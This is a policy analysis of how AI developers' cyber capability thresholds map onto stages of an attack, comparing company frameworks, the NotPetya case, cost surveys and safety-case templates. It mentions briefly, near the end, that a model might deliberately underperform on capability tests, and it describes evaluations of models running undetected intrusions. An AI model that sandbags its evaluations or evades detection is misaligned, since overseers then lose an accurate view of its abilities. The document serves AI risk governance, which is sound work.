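# Which stage of a cyberattack should set the release threshold for AI models

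## The stages of a cyberattack and what a release threshold is

A cyber capability threshold is a level of hacking ability, fixed in advance, at which an AI developer adds safeguards to a model or limits its release. Such thresholds are now common. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

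Hacking takes several skills, and a model may be good at one and poor at another, so a developer has to choose which skill to base the release threshold on. A threshold based on an early step of an attack may block the release of models that help defenders repair software and that no attacker could have used to build a working attack. If the threshold is based on a late step, the first clear sign that a model has passed it may come when somebody is already using the model to do damage.

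### The attack chain

Security analysts describe an attack as a chain of steps from choosing a target to causing the harm. The best-known version is the Cyber Kill Chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin set out in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They adapted its seven phases from American military doctrine on targeting. Attackers first research and choose a target (reconnaissance). They then combine an exploit, which is code that abuses a software flaw, with a program for remote access (weaponization) and send the package to the victim, for example by email (delivery). The code runs on the victim's machine (exploitation) and installs a lasting way back in (installation). The attackers open a channel for controlling the machine (command and control) before they steal, alter or destroy anything (actions on objectives). The attack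 needs every phase to succeed, so a defender can stop it by blocking any one of them.

ATT&CK, a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, is more detailed. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) defines "tactics" as attackers' short-term goals and "techniques" as the means of reaching them. Obtaining passwords, for instance, is a tactic, and the catalogue lists under it the ways attackers have done it. According to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the catalogue now has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks, and it includes a newly added AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The entries come largely from public reports of real intrusions, which keeps the catalogue close to practice but leaves gaps, because most incidents never become public.

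Both models are meant to help defenders monitor their own networks. A division into five stages works better for judging AI models because it separates the skills that developers test. These stages only roughly match those in the two older models.

| Stage | Meaning | Cyber Kill Chain | ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathering information about a target and its weak points | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
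| Vulnerability discovery | Finding a flaw in software that an attacker could abuse | No phase | Part of Resource Development |
| Exploit development | Turning a flaw into working code that abuses it | Part of weaponization | Part of Resource Development |
| Hardened-target exploitation | Making exploits work against current, patched and well-defended systems | Exploitation, where defences are strong | No tactic of its own |
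| Operational deployment | Using access in a live campaign: entering, spreading, staying unnoticed and causing an effect | Delivery, installation, command and control, actions on objectives | The other 13, from Initial Access to Impact |

Thirteen of the 15 tactics that MITRE lists belong to the last stage, and neither model has a separate step for finding a flaw. Yet the Frontier Model Forum notes that nearly all AI developers treat the discovery of previously unknown flaws as a major marker of danger. This mismatch does not prove the developers wrong, because attackers look for flaws on their own computers, where defenders cannot observe them. A catalogue of observed behaviour would therefore contain little about that stage however important it was.

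### Flaws, exploits and hardened targets

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could abuse, and an exploit is working code that does abuse it. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be hard. Many flaws only crash a program. Others are in parts of the software that an outsider cannot reach, or matter only under an unusual configuration. Even a promising flaw may lead nowhere, because modern systems have protections that interfere with an exploit after it has started to run. Similarly, Strom and colleagues write that entries in public exploit databases, which often include sample code, reveal little about when an attacker could use the exploit or how hard that would be. A long list of flaws found by a model is therefore good evidence of how much repair work is needed, but weaker evidence of how many break-ins the model makes possible.

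A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists. A known flaw has been publicly disclosed, usually with a fix that some users have not yet installed. A single exploit often does not get far against well-built software. A web browser, for example, isolates each page from the rest of the computer, so an attacker who takes control of a page still has to break out of it. An exploit chain combines several exploits to get past such barriers.

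A hardened target is a system whose owners have installed the current fixes, configured it carefully and put good defences around it. Several companies' thresholds mention "patched", "hardened" or "state of the art" systems, but the Frontier Model Forum finds limited agreement on what counts as good security practice, so two developers could test the same model against different "hardened" systems and reach opposite conclusions.

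Hutchins and colleagues thought the fearsome reputation of zero-days was exaggerated. "The exploit is but one change in a broader process," they wrote. They illustrated this with three intrusion attempts by one group over seven months. In December the attackers use a zero-day, but the defenders recognise the packaging and block the delivery. In March the attackers get past those defences by reusing the exploit with new packaging and a new delivery route, but a different defence stops them. By June the defenders have protections against most phases of the attack.

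The argument depends on attackers reusing tools and infrastructure because replacing them is expensive. The argument would be weaker if an AI model could cheaply rebuild every part of an attack, but it would mostly hold if the model could only find new zero-days.

### One attack through the five stages

NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world from Ukraine in June 2017, shows that some stages of a cyberattack can matter more than others. The American and British governments blamed Russia for it in February 2018, as Meyer (2018) reported in *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'*. In October 2020, a US grand jury charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. No court has tried these accusations.

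The attackers targeted M.E.Doc, an accounting program that firms in Ukraine used for tax reporting. They had access to its maker's development systems by 14 April 2017, according to *Petya Ransomware*, an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Microsoft (2017) traced the first infections to the program's update service. The choice of M.E.Doc helped the attack considerably, because customers received the malicious code from a supplier they trusted.

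One of the ways the program spread between machines relied on vulnerability discovery and exploit development that other people had already done. The US National Security Agency had built the exploit, called EternalBlue, for a flaw in Windows, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix on 14 March, so by June the flaw was known and computers with the fix were safe from the exploit.

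NotPetya also collected login details from infected machines and used them to enter others, so it could get into patched machines without an exploit that worked against them. CISA judged this the more effective way of spreading in most cases.

The live operation began on 27 June. The program scrambled victims' files and demanded a ransom, but its design gave the attackers no evident way to restore them. Its real purpose was disruption. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, list costs of $670 million at the drug company Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall 45,000 PCs. The eight listed companies in their sample together lost about $1.8 billion. By a conservative estimate, those companies' customers lost a further $7.3 billion, even though the program had not infected them. CyberScoop's *US charges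 Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* reported estimates of the worldwide cost as high as $10 billion. Some of the harm was not financial. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, a hospital network in Pennsylvania lost its most important clinical systems for about a week.

A test of whether a model could find a zero-day would have measured an ability these attackers did not need to spread their malware. But a rich and skilled agency had developed the leaked exploit, and attackers were using it against hospitals within months of the leak. A model that could write exploits of that quality on request might have an effect similar to continual leaks. NotPetya is consistent with both arguments, and it is only one attack by one well-resourced group.

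### Four kinds of threshold

Developers set thresholds in advance because safeguards against severe harm can take a long time to build, and because a company without a prior commitment tends to decide case by case. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of threshold.

A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used in training. Developers can easily measure this computation, and they know the figure before anyone tests the model. But it is a poor guide to danger, because better training methods keep giving small models abilities that once required large ones, and many large models have no harmful abilities. The Forum would use it only as a first filter.

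At the other extreme, a risk threshold limits the expected harm itself, stated as a probability and a size, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money. Aviation regulators set this kind of threshold when they specify an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They have long records and well-understood kinds of failure. Nobody has comparable data for attacks that use AI, so expected harm is the hardest figure for developers to estimate reliably, even though it matters most.

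Capability thresholds, the most common kind, are defined by something a model can do. They are more closely tied to harm than compute thresholds and easier to measure than risk thresholds. Their weakness is that the same ability may be dangerous or harmless depending on who has access to the model and how well the likely targets defend themselves.

An outcome threshold starts from a result the developer considers intolerable. The developer writes scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause that result, then tests whether the model would make those scenarios possible. Meta's cyber thresholds work this way. This method ties the threshold directly to real harm, but realistic scenarios are hard to write and even harder to test.

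Capability thresholds most clearly require a choice of stage, because someone has to name the capability. An outcome threshold refers to a whole attack, but testers can seldom run one and must pick which steps to measure. A risk estimate also depends on which step the estimator thinks is holding attackers back. Only a compute threshold avoids the choice, because it doesn't measure what a model can do, and so it can't distinguish a model that is good at hacking from one that is good at translation.

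### What happens when a model crosses one

A model that crosses a threshold may still be released to the public. The mildest consequence is more testing, and the next is added safeguards. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, try to remove particular knowledge from it, and monitor and filter what users ask and what the model produces. The developer can also restrict the release so that only vetted users get the model or its strongest cyber functions, delay the release until safeguards are ready, or halt development.

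Some of these responses are far more disruptive than others and so need stronger evidence. A false alarm that leads to extra monitoring wastes some money, but one that halts development or keeps a useful model from defenders does much more harm. Several companies therefore use tiers, with lighter measures starting well before the level they regard as intolerable. A developer doesn't have to tie every tier to the same stage of the attack chain.

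Deciding whether a model has crossed the release threshold requires judgement. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to combine several tests because one result will rarely settle the question, and it concedes that the field does not yet know which combination would be enough.

### Five criteria for judging a stage

1. The stage should be a bottleneck for real attackers, meaning the step whose difficulty or cost most limits them. Help with a step that they already find easy changes little. Bottlenecks can occur anywhere in the chain, and they probably differ between an amateur and an intelligence service. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, looked for them with the help of records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks.

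2. Testers should be able to measure it reliably. Capture-the-flag tests, which are self-contained hacking puzzles with checkable answers, are easy to score, but a model may have seen the solutions in training, and developers equip their models with different tools, so that scores are hard to compare. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks with many steps, are more realistic but may contain no defenders. Flynn and colleagues found that existing tests often overlooked how attackers hide and how they keep their access. Measurement is thus weakest in the stage where the harm occurs.

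3. The model should provide uplift at that stage, which is whatever it adds to what an attacker could do without it. A high score does not establish this. Free scanning tools already do much of the work of reconnaissance, and NotPetya's makers had a leaked government exploit to hand. The cleanest evidence comes from controlled trials, in which one group works with the model and another with ordinary resources such as a search engine. The comparison also dates quickly: once anyone can download a similar model, holding back the original achieves less.

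4. Ability at that stage should give warning before harm. Developers need time between the test result and the first serious misuse. It is tempting to assume that early steps in an attack give early warning, but models need not acquire the skills in the order in which attackers use them. A stage is useful as an alarm if models become good at it some time before they become good at whatever else a damaging attack requires.

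5. A limit there should not cost defenders too much. An ability to find flaws serves the attacker who wants to abuse them and the maker who wants to fix them, so a limit on vulnerability discovery falls heavily on defenders. Skill at moving unnoticed through a network has fewer protective uses, though it has some: Strom and colleagues describe security teams that imitate known attackers in order to test an organisation's defences. Restricted release reduces the cost by leaving vetted defenders with access. It does less for the small company or the volunteer maintainer whom nobody has vetted.

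## Where published safety frameworks set the line

AI companies rarely explain why they tie a cyber threshold to one stage of an attack and not another. Readers have to infer the reason from the wording, where an "and" or an "or" can matter a great deal. The Frontier Model Forum has made this easier by collecting six members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026 in one table.

Some of those entries are now out of date. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has new wording for all three of the company's thresholds, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has no threshold for cyberattacks. The OpenAI entry is still current. It comes from the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) said in May was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The April revision of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*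 (2026) did not change the cyber wording.

### The stages that each threshold names

In the table below, "required" means that a model cannot reach the level without helping at that stage. "Example" marks an ability that the company mentions as one way to reach the level. Either A or B is enough to reach the level. Several companies refer to "end-to-end" attacks, which run from the choice of a target to the final damage. A model could carry out such an attack with a stolen password or a known flaw, so the table lists these attacks under operational deployment, not discovery.

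| Threshold | Reconnaissance | Vulnerability discovery | Exploit development | Hardened-target exploitation | Operational deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | – | A | A | B ("reasonably hardened") | B |
| OpenAI, Critical | – | A | A | A and B | B |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | – | – | – | – (typical defences) | Required |
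| Meta, Cyber 2 | – | Required | Required | Partly (current popular software) | – |
| Microsoft, Low (January 2026) | Public information only | – | – | – | – |
| Microsoft, Medium (January 2026) | Example | – | – | – | Low-level phishing |
| Microsoft, High (January 2026) | – | Example | Example | – | Required |
| Microsoft, Critical (January 2026) | – | A | A | B | B |
| Amazon (January 2026) | – | Required | Required | – | – |
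| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No cyberattack threshold | No cyberattack threshold | No cyberattack threshold | No cyberattack threshold | No cyberattack threshold |

Reconnaissance appears only in Microsoft's two lowest levels. But the Forum lists help with attack planning among five abilities worth testing, along with zero-day discovery, complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and autonomous attacks on hardened targets. It advises developers to consider the five together.

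### Finding a flaw is not enough

Nearly every company uses zero-day discovery as a marker, and the Forum regards it as a notable jump from exploiting known weaknesses. But every company threshold that mentions new flaws requires a model to exploit them as well as find them. A model that found many real bugs but could do nothing further with them would not cross any of the thresholds that name a stage.

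Amazon's framework sets the clearest line. A model crosses it by materially helping a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking, discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and also automating their exploitation. A model that is excellent at discovery but poor at exploitation stays below the threshold, so defenders can keep using it to find and fix bugs in their own software.

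Amazon's definition also leaves gaps. It assumes a moderately skilled attacker, so it doesn't cover a skilled exploit writer who is short of flaws to work on and could get a lot out of a model that only finds them. Nor does it cover what happens after a break-in. A model that found no new flaws but could spread through a network with stolen login details, as NotPetya did, would fall below the threshold.

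### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can produce working zero-day exploits, of every severity level, for many hardened critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets.

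For a model at the High level, OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before release. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, and it promises to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model.

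Joining the routes with "or" hedges against choosing the wrong stage. If exploit development turns out not to be what holds attackers back, a model may still cross the line by running whole operations. The "or" also causes more false alarms, because a model that is strong at a stage where attackers don't need help will cross too. It makes a model harder to clear as well, since testers have to rule out both routes, and poor results on exploit-writing tasks don't show whether the model can run a campaign with stolen passwords.

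OpenAI's concern at the High level is that automation could multiply familiar kinds of attack and shift the balance against defenders. Its concern at the Critical level is that attacks using new zero-days or new ways of controlling captured machines are hard to predict. The definition of High introduces its two routes with the words "including by", so they are only examples, and a model that removed some other bottleneck, even in reconnaissance, could in principle qualify. This wording allows for routes OpenAI didn't list, but it makes the threshold hard for an outsider to check.

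*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high". It also objects to the word "automating", because models might make human hackers far more effective well before they automate anything. That objection looks justified given OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal duties. This framework divides cyber offence into three tiers. Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow High and Critical. Tier 1, the lowest, includes "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" that use known methods, and the examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations and advice that helps a campaign last longer. Quite serious help with operational deployment can therefore count as Tier 1 if the methods are familiar and a human does the work.

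The same commentary gives a reasonable argument for tolerating a late threshold. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, and small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse does. But the argument depends on somebody noticing the small cases in time, and it fails for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot take it back.

### Microsoft's four levels

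Microsoft's levels, in the January wording, follow the attack chain most closely. At Low, the model can gather public information about security threats but cannot usefully plan or carry out an attack. At Medium, it helps a low-skilled person with simple phishing or impersonation by partly automating tasks such as choosing targets. At High, it gives real help to someone of low to medium skill in carrying out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example by finding new zero-day exploit chains or writing complex malware. At Critical, it either helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities or enables a well-resourced expert to carry out new and effective strategies against hardened targets.

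The High and Critical levels differ partly in the stage of the attack and partly in how much the attacker needs to know beforehand. Discovery and exploitation appear at both levels. To place a model on this scale, testers therefore have to find out what people of different skill levels can do with it, as well as how the model scores on its own.

The clause about experts is unusual. The Forum finds that frameworks focus on beginners and generally do not cover highly skilled, well-resourced groups such as those behind state-backed attacks. These groups may gain less from a model at first, but they could do the most harm. They also probably need help at different points. A beginner may need help with almost everything, while an expert team that can already run a campaign may only need new exploits. The Forum does not say how a company should weigh a small improvement in thousands of beginners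 against a large one in a single capable group.

Models may not improve in the order of Microsoft's levels. A model that became very good at exploiting software while still mediocre at choosing targets or writing phishing emails would go almost directly to the top of the scale.

### Google's threshold names an outcome

Google has one cyber threshold, "cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches this threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold covers the development, preparation and execution of an attack and doesn't single out any stage.

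A threshold of this kind can't be tied to the wrong stage, and Google doesn't have to rewrite it when attackers change their methods. But Google also uses test results and expert assessments to set "alert thresholds" somewhat below the level itself, which warn that a model may soon reach it. Google therefore chooses the stage when it designs those tests, where outsiders have much less to hold the company to. In April Google introduced "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from misaligned AI, but it has no such lower level for cyberattacks.

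A model that reaches the level may still go on general release if Google judges the remaining risk acceptable. The company considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. It also compares the model with other public models, reasoning that its own release probably adds little risk if a rival's model is about as capable and has weaker safeguards.

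When Google decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, it compares the model with a world without generative AI, but when it decides whether to release the model, it looks at what competitors have already released. The second comparison makes sense if the aim is to measure uplift. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. Google acknowledges part of this problem, writing that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

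Google's rule is also hard to apply because it doesn't specify which stage of an attack to compare. Two models may be equally good at finding flaws but differ widely in their ability to exploit hardened systems, so whether a rival's model is "similarly capable" depends on which stage Google compares.

### Meta's rewritten scenarios

The scenarios behind Meta's outcome thresholds changed considerably between the two versions of its framework.

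Meta's Cyber 1 threshold, as the Forum recorded it, was the automated, end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network protected according to best practice, such as a fully patched network with multi-factor authentication. In version 2, the target has only the security that is "typical for that class of environment", and the model need only contribute substantially to the attack. But the attack must now cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, and the model must make it much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI. Many real victims have ordinary defences, so the new version is probably closer to how damage happens.

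Cyber 2 is still the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software. Version 2 no longer requires that the software follow best security practice or that the model act before defenders could find and fix the flaws. Its scenario involves flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more, on average, to find. This is one of the few numbers in any of these thresholds, though it measures how hard the flaws are to find, not how hard they are to exploit. Cyber 3 covers very large-scale scams and extortion, which need no software flaw and fall largely outside the attack chain.

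Meta also describes its tests in more detail than the wording of a threshold usually allows. It begins with simple capture-the-flag tests and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and requires no more realistic testing. At 75% or above in any one category, Meta provisionally rates the model as high risk and holds back the planned release until it has finished harder tests. Two results that would confirm the rating are:

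- for Cyber 1, completing at least one realistic attack on a corporate-scale network from start to finish, within ten attempts, without setting off any standard alerts;
- for Cyber 2, working code for an agent that exploits a critical flaw in a popular, real piece of software.

The harder tests can also include automating any single step that Meta's threat modelling has identified as a current bottleneck.

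Meta uses an easy-to-run test of puzzle-solving to flag models for further testing, and a realistic test of a later attack stage to decide on release. This seems sensible, but a model that solved few puzzles and was good at phishing, or at moving through a network with stolen passwords, could get a low rating without ever being given the realistic test.

### Anthropic's position

The Forum's table has a cyber entry for Anthropic, which covers the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Its examples range from finding new zero-day exploit chains to running large intrusions that are hard to detect. This was probably never a threshold in the same sense as the others. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) stated that it had adopted capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for autonomous AI research, and listed cybersecurity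 among the other risks it studied.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has four thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic reserves this voluntary policy for the most extreme dangers, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with legal definitions of catastrophe elsewhere. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it introduced to comply with California's law, covers cyber offence and sorts models into tiers of capability.

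*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's risk assessment of that month, reports that offensive cyber still had no chapter, no formal rating and no threshold in the policy. Yet it describes offensive cyber as the biggest driver of change in the assessment, and says Anthropic had kept a model from general release because of its hacking ability.

A company can evidently limit a release on cyber grounds without a cyber threshold in its main safety policy, but then it has made no prior commitment to do so. If Anthropic had decided to release that model immediately, nobody could have shown that it had broken a cyber rule in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

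### The dispute over undefined terms

Most of these thresholds depend on words that have no agreed meaning. The Forum cites "significant", "meaningful" and "material" uplift as examples, and admits that developers must use their own judgement about how much uplift is too much. It suggests that the industry agree on definitions of "significant" uplift and "state of the art" security.

The meaning of "hardened" is unclear even within single documents. OpenAI's High level refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and its Critical level to "hardened" ones, so the word "reasonably" is part of what separates extra safeguards from a halt in development. Meta's scenario for Cyber 1 assumes typical defences, but the abilities listed for it include running intrusions in "hardened" company networks without detection.

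The companies also measure uplift against different baselines. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Meta's is a world without frontier AI. When OpenAI decides which risks to track, it asks whether the harm was already possible with the tools available in about 2021. Amazon counts only help beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide. Those tools presumably include competitors' models. If so, Amazon's baseline rises as competitors release more capable models, while the other baselines stay fixed, and a model that would cross Amazon's threshold one year might fall short of it the next.

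Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reproduces that defense in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores instead. Scores are exact and easy to check, but Meta's 75% figure measures success at puzzles. "Significant uplift" is much closer to what people are worried about, but under that standard a company that wants to sell its model decides how much uplift is significant.

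OpenAI partly deals with this through the burden of proof. It says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. If the company applies this rule consistently, a vague term tends to produce more caution rather than less.

### Harm and capability in the law

METR reports that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law bases its approach to catastrophe on harm, and the definition OpenAI adopted to comply includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

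This is far lower than the bar in the Preparedness Framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya, which caused billions of dollars in losses, falls between the two.

These very different amounts of harm are paired with nearly the same capability thresholds. Tier 3 of OpenAI's legal framework repeats the Critical level almost word for word, and Tier 2 repeats most of High, adding that the help must go to "small organizations". It seems likelier that nobody derived the thresholds from the harm figures than that the same abilities happen to mark both amounts of harm, because there is so little data connecting test results with sums of money.

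The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI focuses more on capability. OpenAI's framework, which also serves as the company's public summary under the code, describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks. A model might make such attacks much easier for newcomers or increase their impact, for example through automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and the scaling-up of attacks. These examples cover most stages of an attack, and the framework does not rank them.

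The code sets conditions for the form of a threshold. In the passage METR quotes, signatories must define risk tiers by what models can do, make the tiers measurable, and always have at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's published cyber tiers end at Tier 3, so if one of its models reaches that tier, the company will have to define a higher one for a more dangerous hacking ability.

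## Threat models that look for the hardest stage

Company thresholds name particular stages of an attack, but the frameworks offer little evidence that those stages are the ones that limit attackers. Threat models, which are structured accounts of how somebody could use an AI model to cause harm, are meant to provide that evidence. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies look for bottlenecks where AI could give attackers meaningful help. The "hardest" stage can mean the one that takes the most resources or the one where attackers fail most often, and the two meanings can lead to different thresholds.

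### What each stage costs an attacker

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured difficulty by cost. They argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to need rare skills or months of work. They propose tracking the price of a basket of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

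To fill the basket, they drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, the security company Mandiant's records of real break-ins, and a public database of major incidents. They chose seven types of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service (overwhelming a service so that it fails), interception of traffic between two parties, zero-day attacks, and two kinds of attack on websites (SQL injection and cross-site scripting).

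The recorded attempts show where attackers ask for help. Some looked up published flaws or the staff of a target organisation. Others wanted malicious scripts, more persuasive fraudulent emails, or a way to find sensitive documents in a large store of files. But the records don't show which requests helped the attackers, so the cost figures come from a separate survey.

For the survey, ten offensive security experts at Google estimated the days of labour and direct expenses needed to repeat each phase of thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, NotPetya and the Equifax data breach. They assumed that a typical Google security expert would do the work without AI. The team priced the labour at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

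| Phase of the Cyber Kill Chain | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

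Weaponization is the most expensive phase, at 35.9% of the total cost. This seems to favour thresholds based on exploits, but weaponization also includes writing malware, and the Cyber Kill Chain has no separate phase for finding a flaw, so the figure doesn't show how much of the cost is discovery and how much is exploit development. The four phases of operational deployment (delivery, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives) together cost nearly as much, at 35.5%. The SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 inflates that total. Without it, the average cost of the final phase falls from $525,000 to $16,500. Reconnaissance is the second most expensive single phase, yet hardly any companies mention it in their thresholds.

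Cost shares also understate what a model could do for a beginner. If AI made weaponization free, a typical attack would cost about 36% less, so an expert could afford roughly three attacks for the price of two. A beginner who could not otherwise write an exploit would be able to carry out attacks for the first time.

The 12,000 attempts come only from known state-linked groups using Gemini, Google's own AI model, so they exclude groups that Google has not identified and anyone using another company's model or one that runs on their own computer. The thirteen attacks all succeeded, so a stage that defeats most attackers may look easy in the few cases where somebody passed it. The AI evidence is also old. The team judged in early 2025 that AI mainly added speed and scale, after testing only Gemini 2.0 Flash.

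### A worked example with invented figures

Chances of failure combine differently from costs. Suppose that an attacker has to get through all five stages and that each has the chance of success shown below, given success at the stages before it. All the figures are invented. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product:

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00225

That is about one attempt in 444. Suppose an AI model makes the attacker certain to succeed at one stage. Raising that stage's chance of success from *p* to 1 multiplies the overall chance by 1/*p*, so help matters most where the attacker was weakest. Perfecting the hardened-target stage multiplies the overall chance by 10, while perfecting the operation only doubles it.

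The picture changes if the attacker has a second way in. Let stolen credentials work with a chance of 0.3, with no need for an exploit. The three exploit stages together succeed with a chance of 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.005. An attacker who tries both ways gets in unless both fail, which happens with a chance of 0.7 × 0.995 if the two are independent. Reconnaissance and the operation are still necessary, so overall success becomes:

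0.9 × 0.5 × [1 − 0.7 × 0.995] ≈ 0.137

| Stage | Chance of success | Effect of perfecting it: exploits only | Effect of perfecting it: exploits or stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 0.9 | × 1.11 | × 1.11 |
| Vulnerability discovery | 0.2 | × 5 | × 1.05 |
| Exploit development | 0.25 | × 4 | × 1.03 |
| Hardened-target exploitation | 0.1 | × 10 | × 1.10 |
| Operational deployment | 0.5 | × 2 | × 2 |

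Perfecting the hardened-target stage now raises the chance of success by only about 10%, slightly less than perfecting reconnaissance, which was already easy. Perfecting the operation still doubles the chance of success, because attackers must carry it out whichever way they get in. So an extremely hard stage may not be much of a bottleneck if attackers can bypass it. Estimating how often they do so requires incident data.

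Models also tend to improve at several stages together. If a model mastered all three exploit stages, success would rise 200-fold for the attacker who depends on exploits and 3.3-fold for the attacker who also has stolen credentials. Both increases are far larger than those from mastering any one of the three stages, so a developer who tests each stage separately and finds each gain tolerable could still badly underestimate the combined gain.

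The calculation leaves out the number of attempts. A model that let an attacker attack twice as many targets, without improving their skill, would cause as many extra break-ins as one that perfected the operation. The calculation also leaves out the size of the harm, so a break-in at a corner shop counts the same as one at a hospital network.

It also leaves out how defenders respond. Suppose they react to the thefts by adding a second login check, which cuts the chance that stolen credentials work from 0.3 to 0.03. Perfecting the hardened-target stage would then multiply success by about 2.25 and again matter more than perfecting the operation. The right stage for a threshold can therefore depend on how well the likely victims protect their passwords.

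### Arguing from what a model cannot do

If an attack needs every stage, making one stage impossible is enough to stop it. That reasoning once gave developers a fairly simple argument for releasing a model. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) set out this argument in detail when leading models still failed most serious hacking tests. The paper came from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Regulators and engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and railways.

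The template starts with the easiest ways a model could help someone do serious damage, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In the main example, a technical non-expert wants to attack critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model would not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

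The developer gives the model two sets of capture-the-flag tests, one for discovery and one for exploitation. Failing either set is enough to support the safety claim, provided the tests are good stand-ins for the real tasks. A model that is excellent at finding flaws could therefore still pass as safe because it could not exploit them. The company thresholds that require both abilities use the same logic.

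Goemans and colleagues also list ways in which the argument could fail, which they call defeaters:

- A developer under commercial pressure might choose tests that its model does badly on.
- Skills that look harmless in separate tests might combine into something more dangerous.
- Testers might get less out of the model than a determined attacker would, for instance because they gave it poor tools or because a state has better data for training it further.
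- The model might deliberately underperform, though the team thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024.

Nobody can write a test in advance for an entirely new kind of attack, so the template relies instead on monitoring after release and on the developer's ability to take the model offline. The developer cannot take it offline once people have downloaded it.

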